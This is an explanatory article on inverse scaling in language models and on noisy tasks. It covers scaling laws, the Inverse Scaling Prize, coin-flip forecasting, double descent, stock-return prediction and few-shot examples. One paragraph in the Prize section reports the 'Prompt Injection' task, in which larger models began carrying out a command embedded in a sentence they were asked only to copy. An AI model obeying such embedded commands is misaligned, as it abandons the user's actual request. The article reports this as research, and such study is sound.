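# Inverse scaling on noisy tasks, and the part played by memorisation and human bias

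## What inverse scaling and a noisy task are

Inverse scaling is a pattern in machine learning in which performance on a task gets worse as models get larger or receive more training compute. The term comes from research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. More parameters, text and computation have improved these models' results on most of the tasks that researchers measure. A noisy task is one in which chance decides much of the outcome, or in which the evidence is too weak to settle the answer. Examples include betting on a coin, forecasting an epidemic and guessing a stranger's profession from one sentence about them.

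Inverse scaling and noisy tasks belong together because larger models are better at finding patterns, and a noisy task contains fewer real patterns than it seems to. Even so, many larger models do better than smaller ones on such tasks. When a larger model does worse, the cause may be how it was trained, how the prompt was worded or how the answers were scored, much more than its size.

### How language models learn, and what size usually does

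A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. Its developers train it by next-token prediction. They run a very large collection of text through the model and slightly adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. A large model has many billions of parameters. The loss measures the model's error. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01.

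Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss on fresh text falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as parameters, data or compute increase. For a model with N parameters and plenty of data, their fit is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The gain is dependable and small. By the same formula, halving the loss takes roughly nine thousand times as many parameters.

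Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten out before it reaches zero, and later versions of the formula build this in. The most widely used one, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write it in *Small-Scale Experiments*, is

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

with p for parameters, d for the amount of data, and fitted constants for the rest. As p and d grow, the last two terms shrink towards nothing and ε remains. Such curves are fits to a measured range, with slopes that differ from one regime to another, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating them as universal theorems. They can also be hard to see at small sizes. Lourie and colleagues, working with models of 4 to 34 million parameters, found no visible law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and an accurate one only with 256. A badly tuned small model can therefore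 distort a comparison with a larger one before any question about the task arises.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used to train a model. A common estimate, from Kaplan and colleagues, is six operations per parameter per training token. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. Because compute depends on both factors, models with different parameter counts can use the same amount. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters that was trained with about the same compute.

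*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), the source of much of the field's vocabulary, uses "larger" to mean trained with more compute, whether that compute went into more parameters or more data. It adds that even this measure can mislead when comparing models from different developers, who balance parameters and data differently.

Capability is different from size. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, rank models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of scores on standard benchmarks. They point out that the index varies with release date, training methods and each company's practices. A decline in performance as the index rises therefore does not by itself show that size is responsible.

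A base model is a language model trained only on next-token prediction. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because text often does. Developers turn base models into assistants by post-training. They may train the model further on examples of instructions and good replies, or on outputs that people rated highly. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model so that its outputs score higher according to a second model fitted to human preferences. Most of the models in the early work on inverse scaling were base models, whereas public chatbots have had post-training. This difference matters when applying older results to current products.

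Users and testers then steer the trained model with a prompt, the text they give it. A prompt may include solved examples that show the model what to do, called few-shot examples; a prompt without them is called zero-shot. The model's parameters don't change, so anything it learns from the examples lasts only while they are in the prompt.

### Inverse, U-shaped and inverted-U scaling

Loss is an average over a large amount of ordinary text. Any particular task makes up a tiny and often unusual share of that text, so performance on it can fall while the average improves. In some cases, getting better at predicting text directly makes performance on the task worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the typical case, in which a wrong answer is the more likely continuation under next-token prediction, so a better predictor chooses it more consistently.

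Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The trend also depended heavily on the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the performance of one research group's models rose and fell, while that of another's improved steadily. The two groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. Inverse scaling is thus one of several kinds of irregularity, and a single plot is weak evidence for it.

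In inverse scaling, performance gets worse as models get larger, over the whole range of sizes that researchers have tested. In U-shaped scaling, it gets worse at first and then recovers in still larger models. In inverted-U scaling, it improves at first and then declines.

An example from McKenzie and colleagues shows how accuracy could fall and then recover as models grow. The prompt reads "A beagle is not a type of _____?" and offers "dog" and "pigeon". A very small model cannot handle the multiple-choice format and scores near 50%. A larger one can handle the format and strongly associates beagles with dogs, but it ignores the "not", so it consistently picks "dog" and scores below chance. A still larger model might account for the negation and answer correctly, so accuracy would rise again. On a set of 300 such questions, many series of models, including the GPT-3 base models, dropped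 below chance beyond about 10²² training FLOPs. The accuracy of post-trained GPT-3 models followed a U shape over the same range of sizes.

The opposite pattern appeared on a task called Prompt Injection, in which the model has to copy or capitalise a sentence that itself contains a command, such as an order to list the Seven Dwarves. The smallest models could not copy the sentence. By about 10²¹ FLOPs models had mastered the task, but beyond that point results worsened because the models began to carry out the command. McKenzie and colleagues class this as inverted-U scaling. The organisers' earlier announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, calls the same trend U-shaped because it describes the loss, which fell and then rose. The label therefore depends on what the vertical axis measures.

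Many of the declines in performance first reported in 2022 at least partly reversed in larger models, but new cases continue to appear. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared openly available models that take images as well as text, and found that smaller models outperformed larger ones in a minority of comparisons, mostly in spatial reasoning across several images, visual perception and certain science subjects.

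### Signal, noise and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and each flip is independent of the others. The 60% is signal, the part of the outcome that the available information can predict. Everything else about a given flip is noise. Always guessing heads is right 60% of the time, and in the long run no method based on past flips can beat that.

Many people would be tempted to match the coin by calling "heads" on 60% of flips and "tails" on the rest. They would be right 52% of the time on average, with 36% from flips where the call and the coin are both heads (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% from flips where both are tails (0.4 × 0.4). More generally, a forecaster who calls "tails" on a share t of the flips scores 0.6 − 0.2t on average. The reason for calling tails makes no difference, because past flips carry no information about which future flips will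 land tails.

Forecasters usually state probabilities, and for these a standard measure of error is the Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Lower is better. If the forecaster states the same probability q every time, the expected score is

0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.6)²

The 0.24 is irreducible error, the part that no forecast can remove. The squared term is reducible and vanishes only at q = 0.6.

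| Stated probability of heads | Expected Brier score | Of which avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

A forecaster who knows nothing about the coin and says 0.5 does much better here than one who has correctly noticed that heads is more likely and says 0.9. Scoring only whether each call is right would reverse that order, because 0.9 counts as calling heads, which is right 60% of the time, while 0.5 means guessing at random, which is right half the time. The choice of score can therefore decide which model appears better.

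Language-model loss has the same structure. If loss is measured as −ln p, the best possible forecast for this coin has an expected loss of 0.673, which is the coin's entropy, the standard measure of its unpredictability. Forecasting 0.9 instead gives an expected loss of 0.984, of which 0.311 is avoidable. The constant ε in the scaling formula corresponds to the 0.673. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets ε as an estimate of the entropy of the data, and the rest of the loss as a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Even a perfect model would have some loss because text is partly unpredictable, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes in passing. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) makes the same point formally for a predictor that knows everything about the process behind the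 data. More data and a larger model can reduce only the loss above this minimum.

This arithmetic is the main reason to worry that larger models may do worse on noisy tasks. Suppose a small model has learned only that heads is more common and predicts heads every time, which already puts it at the ceiling of 60% accuracy. Suppose a larger model also picks up that tails came up every third time in the last nine flips, and predicts that the pattern will continue. It makes the same predictions as the small model except when the pattern points to tails, where it is right 40% of the time instead of 60%. When a simple rule already reaches the ceiling, finding extra patterns can lower the score or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it.

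A larger model need not make this mistake. It could inspect the same nine flips, give the pattern little weight, and keep predicting "heads", and it might well be better at that too. The ceiling on accuracy also depends on the available information. If a high-speed camera recorded how the coin leaves the thumb, some of the noise would become predictable, the ceiling would rise above 60%, and finding patterns would improve the predictions.

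Chance affects the measurement as well as the task. In a test of 100 flips, the score of the always-heads rule has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, and the guesser who is right 52% of the time in the long run will match or beat the rule in about one test in nine. A decline of a few points between two models on a short, noisy test may therefore be due to chance.

### Four kinds of noisy task

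The same coin can set four different problems, and what counts as a good answer is different in each.

The simplest noisy task is predicting a chance outcome, such as the next flip of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The best forecast for heads is 0.6, but the score depends on how the coin lands, so one flip is almost no evidence of the forecaster's skill, and judging that skill takes a long series of flips. Merrill and colleagues use tasks of this kind, including predicting the course of measles outbreaks, house prices and the treasury of a civilisation in a strategy game. For forecasts of a quantity, such as a case count, they use the continuous ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score that covers every possible threshold at once.

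Judging a decision made under chance looks similar, but the question has a definite answer that one can compute. Suppose the coin pays 10 dollars on heads and costs 10 dollars on tails. The expected value of the bet, the average result with each outcome weighted by its probability, is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 dollars. Anna takes the bet and loses. If expected value is the standard, she decided well regardless of the result. The noise is in the surrounding story, as in Hindsight Neglect, a test in which the outcome of the bet goes against the odds.

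In other cases the evidence does not settle the question. If a coin has landed under a cup and nobody can see which side is up, the right response is to say so or give the odds. McKenzie and colleagues discuss a social version, in which a model completes sentences about whether a boy or a girl will grow up to be a good doctor. Nothing in the sentence favours either, so any difference in the probabilities must come from what the model absorbed in training. They cite earlier work in which larger models showed more of this bias when the context was ambiguous. The model should withhold judgement, but a test can detect this only if it gives the model a way to do so.

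The last kind is producing randomness on request. A model asked to simulate a hundred flips of the coin should return about sixty heads in no particular order. Answering heads every time is the best way to predict the coin but a useless way to simulate it, while the guesser who scored only 52% as a predictor is a perfect simulator. No single output can be wrong, so one has to collect many and compare their frequencies and order with what chance would give.

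These differences limit how far a finding generalises. Training that concentrates a model's probability on the likeliest answer would make it predict the coin correctly more often, worsen its Brier score if that probability rose past 0.6, and ruin its simulations of the coin. Someone who reported only one of these results could describe the same model as improved or damaged.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

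Most of the best-known examples of inverse scaling come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that ran from 27 June to 27 October 2022. Organiser Ameya Prabhu and his colleagues wanted to study inverse scaling but had trouble finding cases of it, according to *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* in Communications of the ACM. They offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. McKenzie and colleagues published their analysis of the contest in 2023.

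Entrants submitted at least 300 questions with answers, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it. The organisers then ran the questions on further series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Some of these models were kept private to prevent entrants from testing questions on every model and keeping, knowingly or not, only those that a particular series got wrong. Some models had been post-trained, which allowed a comparison with base models.

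The organisers also had to check that the answers were correct, because a set of true-or-false questions with the labels swapped would show inverse scaling only because the labels were wrong. Paid crowdworkers, who could use the internet, answered a random sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task and agreed with the entrants' labels 98% to 100% of the time. A fall in performance on these tasks therefore means that larger models did worse on questions that people find easy.

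The contest drew 99 submissions, 50 in the first round and 49 in the second. The organisers announced "over 80" unique submissions, probably because entrants could revise a first-round task and resubmit it. Eleven won third prizes. The organisers gave no second or grand prizes, mainly because many of the tasks did not show convincingly that failure would have serious real-world consequences. The grand prize also required a strict decline in performance at every step up in model size, across all the public and private models.

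The results show that such tasks exist and that the declines often appear in models from several companies. They can't be used to estimate how common inverse scaling is, because the entrants searched for tasks that show it. The count of 46 ordinary tasks by Lourie, Hu and Cho is a better guide to its frequency, though it covers one research group's models.

McKenzie and colleagues sort the winning tasks by four proposed causes. Four tasks fall under strong prior, where the model repeats memorised text when the prompt calls for something else, as in Memo Trap, where it has to give a famous saying a new ending. One falls under unwanted imitation, where the model reproduces undesirable patterns in its training text, such as people's errors in logic. Four fall under distractor task, where the model solves an easier problem that resembles the real one, as with the beagle. Two fall under spurious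 few-shot examples, where the model follows an accidental pattern in correctly solved examples. The paper presents these causes as hypotheses, based more on the design of the tasks and the shape of the curves than on experiments that switch a cause on and off.

Of the eleven winning tasks, only Hindsight Neglect involves odds, and its right answer follows from a short calculation. None of the tasks requires a random choice or a forecast that later events could confirm or refute. Into the Unknown comes closest to involving unsettled evidence. The model reads a short story that leaves something unexplained and picks which of two further facts would help explain it. Even so, one option is plainly right, and the crowdworkers agreed with the label in 98% of cases.

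## How a larger model fits noise, and when that does harm

The oldest worry about large models and noise is overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data and so makes worse predictions on new data. We can learn little about it from the prize tasks, because their questions have clear answers and the entrants had no control over the models' training. Linear regression is a better place to start. A larger model there is one with more parameters, and we can calculate how much harm each extra parameter does, which depends mainly on how strong the signal is.

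### A regression with almost no signal

Suppose an analyst wants to predict a monthly outcome, such as the return on a share index, from 120 months of data. The outcome has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An interest rate accounts for 0.01 of that variance, and the other 0.99 is noise. If the analyst ignores the data and predicts 0 every month, the expected squared error is 1. Knowing the exact effect of the interest rate would reduce that error only to 0.99.

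The analyst doesn't know the effect and estimates it by least squares, the standard method, which picks the coefficients that give the smallest squared error on the training data. She also doesn't know which features matter, so she puts in p of them: the interest rate and p − 1 others that have nothing to do with the outcome. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the expected squared error on new months is

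s²(1 + p/(n − p − 1))

where s² is the noise variance (0.99) and n is the number of months (120). Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the formula and credit this part of it to earlier work by Breiman and Freedman.

| Number of features | Expected error on the training months | Expected error on new months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (predict the average) | 1.00 | 1.000 |
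| 1 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.007 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.033 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 6.20 |

An irrelevant feature will correlate slightly, by chance, with the noise in these 120 months. Least squares therefore gives it a coefficient, which lowers the error on the training months. The correlation doesn't recur in new months, so there the coefficient only adds error. With 60 features, the training error has halved and the error on new months has doubled.

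Only the one-feature model beats predicting the average, by 0.002. Rearranging the formula shows that a model with p features beats the average only if n > 100p + 1. Two features need more than 201 months of data, and 60 need more than 6,001, or about 500 years. The multiplier is as high as 100 because the signal is weak. If the features accounted for half of the variance, the condition would be n > 2p + 1, and 60 features would need just over ten years of data.

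### Past the point of a perfect fit

Once there are as many features as months, least squares can reproduce every training outcome exactly, noise included. Statisticians call this point the interpolation threshold. Near it, fitting every data point takes very large coefficients, and predictions for new months become very inaccurate. In the formula of Belkin and colleagues, the expected error is infinite when the number of features is from 119 to 121.

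Beyond the threshold, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, so the outcome depends on which set the method picks. The usual choice is the minimum-norm fit, the set with the smallest sum of squares. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, point out that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that also trains neural networks, arrives at this fit if the coefficients start at zero. The expected error on new months is then

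b²(1 − n/p) + s²(1 + n/(p − n − 1))

where b² is the signal variance (0.01). It comes to 1.99 with 240 features, 1.11 with 1,200 and 1.01 with 12,000. The error has fallen for a second time as the model grew, which is why researchers call the pattern double descent.

The second fall happens because more features give the method more ways to fit the same 120 outcomes. It can fit them with many small coefficients, which do less damage on new months but also capture less of the signal. On average the minimum-norm fit recovers a fraction n/p of the true effect, which is a tenth with 1,200 features and a hundredth with 12,000. The largest models therefore come close to predicting the average, and their error falls towards 1 but never below it. Hastie and colleagues show that this holds generally for independent features of equal variance if the signal is no stronger than the noise.

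The harm goes away if the analyst shrinks the fit. Ridge regression does this with a penalty for large coefficients. In the setting that Hastie and colleagues analyse for such features, ridge regression with the best penalty beats the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of features to observations. They also show that, given enough data, one can find the best penalty by leaving out each observation in turn and predicting it from the rest. A cruder method is to multiply every prediction by the same constant. For the model with 1,200 features, the best constant is about 0.009, which lowers the error from 1.11 to 0.99999. For the interest rate alone, the best constant is about 0.54, and the error is 0.995. Shrinkage thus removes the large model's harm by discarding more than 99% of each forecast, and what remains has almost no predictive value.

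More features do help when the signal is strong and nobody can tell in advance which features carry it. Belkin and colleagues give an example with 100 weak features, 40 observations and a signal variance 25 times the noise variance. Using all 100 features gives an expected error of about 0.67, compared with 1.04 for using none, and no random selection of fewer than 40 features does as well. If the analyst could add the most useful features first, the error would be lowest at some number below 40. A larger model can make up for not knowing which features are useful here because the signal-to-noise ratio of 25 is far above the 1.7 that their condition requires. In the interest-rate example, the ratio is about 0.01.

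Hastie and colleagues describe another favourable case, in which thousands of features are imperfect measurements of the same few underlying quantities. Each added feature then improves the estimate of those quantities, and the error can keep falling as the model grows. They note that this case matches the behaviour of neural networks better than the case of independent features.

### Wrong labels in image recognition

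Researchers studying neural networks can control the noise by deliberately mislabelling some of the training data, as in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Enigma of Deep Double Descent*.

 

That 2024 paper describes five-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels replaced by wrong ones. Test error peaked near the interpolation threshold, and the peak was higher when more labels were wrong. The peak also moved towards larger networks, since fitting more wrong labels takes more parameters. It appeared even with no added noise, which the paper tentatively attributes to errors already present in the labels.

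The peak also appears under more realistic training. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found it in ResNets, a common design for image recognition, trained with 20% wrong labels and the usual training aids. The effect is older than deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in both a ResNet and a linear model, and traces the first reports to about three decades before the name "double descent" became popular.

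Longer training can make test error rise and then fall, just as adding parameters can. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) tracked the test error of ResNets on CIFAR-10 during training, with up to 10% wrong labels and ten random starts for each setting. In networks of standard width or wider, the error fell, rose and fell again when more than 2.5% of the labels were wrong. Below that level, no width showed the effect, and narrow networks showed little of it at any level of noise. More compute therefore makes a network worse during part of training, but only if the data are noisy enough and the network is large enough to fit the noise.

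When performance follows these curves, a researcher who tests only a few models can easily draw the wrong conclusion. On the same task and data, they will see inverse scaling if they test sizes just below the threshold and steady improvement if they test sizes above it.

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) classifies methods that fit their training data perfectly by how their error on new data changes as the training set grows. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible value, and catastrophic if the predictions become useless. Tempered overfitting falls between the two, with the error settling above the best possible value. The paper reports that many ordinary methods, including the kinds of deep networks used in practice, fall in this middle group.

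The coin that lands heads 60% of the time is a simple example of tempered overfitting. Suppose a method stores every past flip and predicts each new one by copying the most similar stored flip, such as the one closest in time of day. It fits its training data perfectly. On new flips it is right 52% of the time, the same as the guesser who tries to match the coin, because it is copying one random flip to predict another. A million more stored flips would not help. The damage depends on how noisy the data is. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the method would be right 82% of the time instead of 90%, and with a two-headed coin it would make no mistakes. Similarly, when the regression has ten times as many features as months, the minimum-norm fit has an error of about 1.11 whether there are 120 months of data or 120,000.

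### Shortcuts and memorised exceptions

A large model's extra capacity can also change which pattern it learns. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studied data in which an irrelevant feature, such as the background of a photograph, usually goes with the right answer. In simulations and on two image datasets, making a model much larger than it needed to be to fit its training data could raise its error on the minority of cases where that feature points to the wrong answer, even as its average error fell. The paper attributes this to training favouring solutions that require the model to memorise fewer examples.

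In an invented example of how this could work, a training set has 1,000 photographs of boats and cars. In 950 of them the background fits the object, with water behind the boats and road behind the cars, and in the other 50 it doesn't. The object's shape is the real cue, but the photographs are blurred and the shape is misleading in 100 of them. To fit every photograph, a model has to memorise 50 exceptions if it goes by background and 100 if it goes by shape. A model that relies on the background therefore has less to memorise, but it will be right on only the 95% of new photographs where the background fits the object.

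The standard remedy is to give the minority more weight in training, so that the 50 unusual photographs count as much as the other 950. This works on a small model that can't memorise. Going by background now has a weighted error of 50%, and going by shape 10%, so the model learns to use shape. A large model can memorise the exceptions and reach zero error either way, so there are no errors for the extra weight to magnify, and going by background still leaves fewer exceptions to memorise. Throwing away 900 of the ordinary photographs works better. Among the 100 that remain, going by background still leaves 50 exceptions, while going by shape leaves only ten. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, discarding majority examples gave large models a low error on the minority, while reweighting failed.

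Noise matters here because it adds to the exceptions a model must memorise if it goes by shape, the real cue. If the photographs were sharp and shape misled in only 2% of them, the model would have to memorise only 20 exceptions, and shape would be the better choice even on the full training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regression setting, that relying on spurious cues such as the background can improve predictions as long as new data resemble the training data. A larger model may therefore do better on an ordinary test and worse on one built to separate the two cues.

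### Stock returns and the virtue of complexity

Stock returns resemble the monthly outcome in the regression example. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, notes that statistical models rarely explain more than 5% of the variation in returns. Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, claimed that models with more parameters than observations predict the US stock market better than simple ones do. This contradicts the argument so far, which implies that a model with thousands of parameters should do badly.

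Kelly (2025), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, sets out the experiment and the case for it. (Bryan Kelly works at Yale University and at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm.) The researchers forecast the monthly return of a broad index of US shares from 1926 to 2020, using 15 predictors that include interest rates, inflation, dividend yields and the previous month's return. They make each feature by adding up the predictors with new random weights and passing the sum through a sine function. They fit a ridge regression to the latest 12 months, forecast the next month, and invest in proportion to the forecast, then repeat this each month. They use up to 12,000 features, a thousand for every month of training data.

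The average return kept rising with the number of features. The annual Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset divided by its standard deviation, reached about 0.4. Most of the return was beyond what an investor would earn by holding the index. This excess had a t-statistic of 2.9, and values above about 2 are conventionally considered unlikely to be chance. Kelly advises using as many features as one can compute.

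Kelly and his co-authors assume that the true relation is unknown and complex, so each added feature captures a little more of it, whereas in the interest-rate example the first feature contained all of the signal. The minimum-norm fit or a ridge penalty keeps the coefficients small. They also judge the model by trading profit, and a forecast with a large squared error can still make money, so whether the larger model is better again depends on the score. The model with 1,200 irrelevant and relevant features had an error of 1.11, worse than predicting the average. Its forecasts still lean very slightly in the right direction, so betting in proportion to them would earn 0.001 a month on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.33.

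Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money on past data but disputes that it learned anything from its 12-month training window. Whenever features outnumber observations, the forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in that window, with the most weight on months whose predictors are similar to today's. For these random features, the similarity is roughly exp(−2d²), where d is the distance between a training month's predictors and today's. It falls from 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 to 0.14 at a distance of 1.

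Predictors such as dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the months in a 12-month window that are most similar to the current one are nearly always the latest. The forecast is then in effect an average of recent returns, and the strategy bets that recent gains will continue, which traders call momentum. In volatile periods the predictors move further apart, the weights on past returns shrink and the strategy invests less. The weights don't depend on the returns themselves. On this account the model would follow momentum whether or not momentum worked, and it happened to work, mostly before the 1970s.

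In one test of this account, Nagel compares the 12,000-feature model with a simple rule that gives linearly declining weights to the past 12 months and invests less when the predictors are volatile. The rule had a higher information ratio (extra return over the market per unit of risk), at 0.39 compared with the model's 0.26. Controlling for the rule removed about two-thirds of the model's extra return, and the remainder had a t-statistic of 0.9.

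Nagel then added an artificial component to the data that made gains tend to reverse. The model still bought after gains, and its extra return turned negative. The t-statistic was −1.8, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a model that had learned the reversals should have profited from them. In another test, he randomly flipped the signs of the monthly shocks to the predictors, which destroyed most of the predictors' information but kept their persistence and volatility. The information ratio fell only from 0.255 to 0.228. He acknowledges that this test is not conclusive, because volatility might itself help to predict returns.

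The Sharpe ratio is also limited because 12 months of data can inform a model about only 12 directions in the space of features, however many coefficients it has. Nagel calculates that with 12,000 relevant features and the noise level from the original paper's numerical example, the best attainable Sharpe ratio is about 0.017 a year. Even without noise, it would be about 0.10, well below the roughly 0.30 in the experiment's comparable results.

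Nagel also summarises other criticisms. Jonathan Berk objected in 2023 that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 sets of random features, which no investor could have earned. Daniel Buncic found in 2025 that averaging the forecasts from those sets before measuring performance removes the advantage of complexity. Kelly and Malamud answered Buncic that an average of many simple models is in effect a complex model. That is a fair reply to his comparison, but it also means that the number of features in each model is a poor measure of complexity.

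In their full response, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or evidence. They distinguish nominal from effective complexity and examine how complex models learn from small samples. Nagel describes a test they ran with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones. The strategy failed on the artificial predictors, which suggests that the real ones carry information. Nagel objects that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the test also removed the changes in volatility on which his explanation depends. The strategy still worked in his sign-flipping test, which keeps those changes.

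Later work is mostly about when complexity helps. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that limited data can hide real predictability, and uses up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on how predictable returns are. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) deals with the problem that complex models need long histories, which include periods when markets worked differently. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) argues that the critiques need not overturn the core evidence, but that performance depends on how a method selects among the many features.

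In the work closest to the regression example, Laguerre compares random-feature ridge regression with a forecast of zero. He derives a minimum penalty below which the regression cannot beat that forecast, however strong the signal. Above that minimum, a weaker signal requires more shrinkage, and in some settings no amount is enough. If the signal is weaker in new data than in the training data, the resulting distortion of the error grows with the number of features. Even so, a trading strategy built on his estimated minimum penalty did better in his tests than a simple bet on short-term reversals.

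As of 2026 the dispute is unresolved, but the two sides are closer on the general principle than on the famous result. Nagel himself expects large models with proper shrinkage to beat arbitrary small ones when there is enough data. He points to work on individual stocks in which 360 months of training data gave better results than 12, as one would expect if the model were really learning. In the index experiment, 12 months did better than longer windows. That, together with the reversal test, makes his explanation of the 12-month result more convincing.

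### Text that a model sees only once

One serious objection to applying these lessons to language models is that they see most of their training text only once. In a single pass, the model predicts each token before training on it, so the training loss is measured on new text. Memorising a passage can lower the loss on that passage only if it appears again. The gap in the regression table, between an error of 0.5 on old data and 2.0 on new data, therefore cannot arise.

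The scaling results support the objection. If larger models were overfitting in the ordinary sense, their loss on fresh text would eventually rise with size, but Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls steadily. Counting parameters as regression features also gives an absurd answer. GPT-3 trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and at that ratio plain least squares would multiply the noise variance by 2.4.

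The objection is weaker where text repeats, as popular passages do on the web, and memorised passages cause problems of their own. If the analyst copied her 120 months of data ten times, she would have 1,200 rows but get the same coefficients, so her 60-feature model would still have an error of 2.0. With 1,200 different months, the error would be 1.04. Uneven repetition is worse. If one of 120 measurements appears 100 times in the data and the rest appear once, their average is slightly less reliable than an average of five separate measurements. A language model is far more flexible than an average and may be able to store a repeated passage without distorting much else, so these examples show how repetition could do harm but don't measure how much it does in language models.

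Small samples can also mislead a model that sees each passage only once, because a collection of trillions of tokens may contain very few passages about a narrow subject. Suppose the training text records ten flips of the 60% coin, and a model uses the share of heads among them as its forecast. Its expected Brier score is 0.264, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. It would need 24 flips to match that score. A larger model that tracked such frequencies more closely could therefore do worse than a smaller one that stayed near 0.5, unless it also learned that ten flips are weak evidence of the coin's bias.

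Classical overfitting describes post-training better, because the datasets are much smaller and developers may train on them several times. A prompt contains even less data. It may have only a dozen few-shot examples, the same as the number of months in the disputed stock-market windows, and a pattern among so few can easily arise by chance.

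## Chance patterns in the prompt's examples

A model often answers a question differently after reading few-shot examples, an effect researchers call in-context learning. The model has to infer the user's intended task from a handful of solved cases, which usually fit more than one task.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a prompt describes ten bets and labels each one Y for a good decision or N for a bad one. Before seeing the labels, an ideal reader assigns a 98% probability to their being random, 1% to the rule "Y if the expected value is positive" and 1% to the rule "Y if the person won". Both rules then match all ten labels. Random labels would match them only once in 1,024 times, so the probability that the labels are random falls to about 5% and the probability of each rule rises to about 48%. The examples are strong evidence against random labels, but they don't help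 the reader choose between the two rules. If the reader had started out thinking the rule about winning was three times as likely as the other, it would still think so.

An eleventh bet can break the tie if it wins against the odds and is labelled N, which contradicts the rule about winning. Even if one label in twenty is a mistake, that example shifts the odds between the two rules by a factor of 19 against the rule about winning. A hundred more bets on which the rules agree would not change those odds.

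It is unclear how closely language models follow this ideal. Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe conflicting earlier findings in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. In one study, putting random labels on the examples barely hurt performance, which suggests that the models mostly relied on what they had learned in training. Other studies found that small transformers (the network design behind most language models) can learn from examples in a prompt much as ridge regression does.

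### Hindsight Neglect

An anonymous entrant to the Inverse Scaling Prize built a task around such a link. In the first of ten solved examples, Michael has a 91% chance of losing 900 dollars and a 9% chance of earning 5 dollars. He plays and loses, and his decision is labelled wrong. In the second, David has a 70% chance of earning 250 dollars and a 30% chance of losing 5 dollars. He plays and wins, and his decision is labelled right. In all ten examples, the person wins if the expected value is positive and loses if it is negative.

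The final question breaks the pattern. David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of earning 5, and he plays and wins 5. The expected value is

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70 dollars

so the bet was a mistake even though it won. A model that follows the rule about winning will approve of it.

The entrant chose ten examples in which the outcome matched the expected value, but a user could write a prompt like this by accident. If each bet had a 90% chance of turning out as its expected value suggests, all ten would do so 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the chance were 70%, this would happen less than 3% of the time. Clear-cut bets are therefore the most likely to hide the difference between the two rules, and they also seem the natural choice for teaching someone about expected value.

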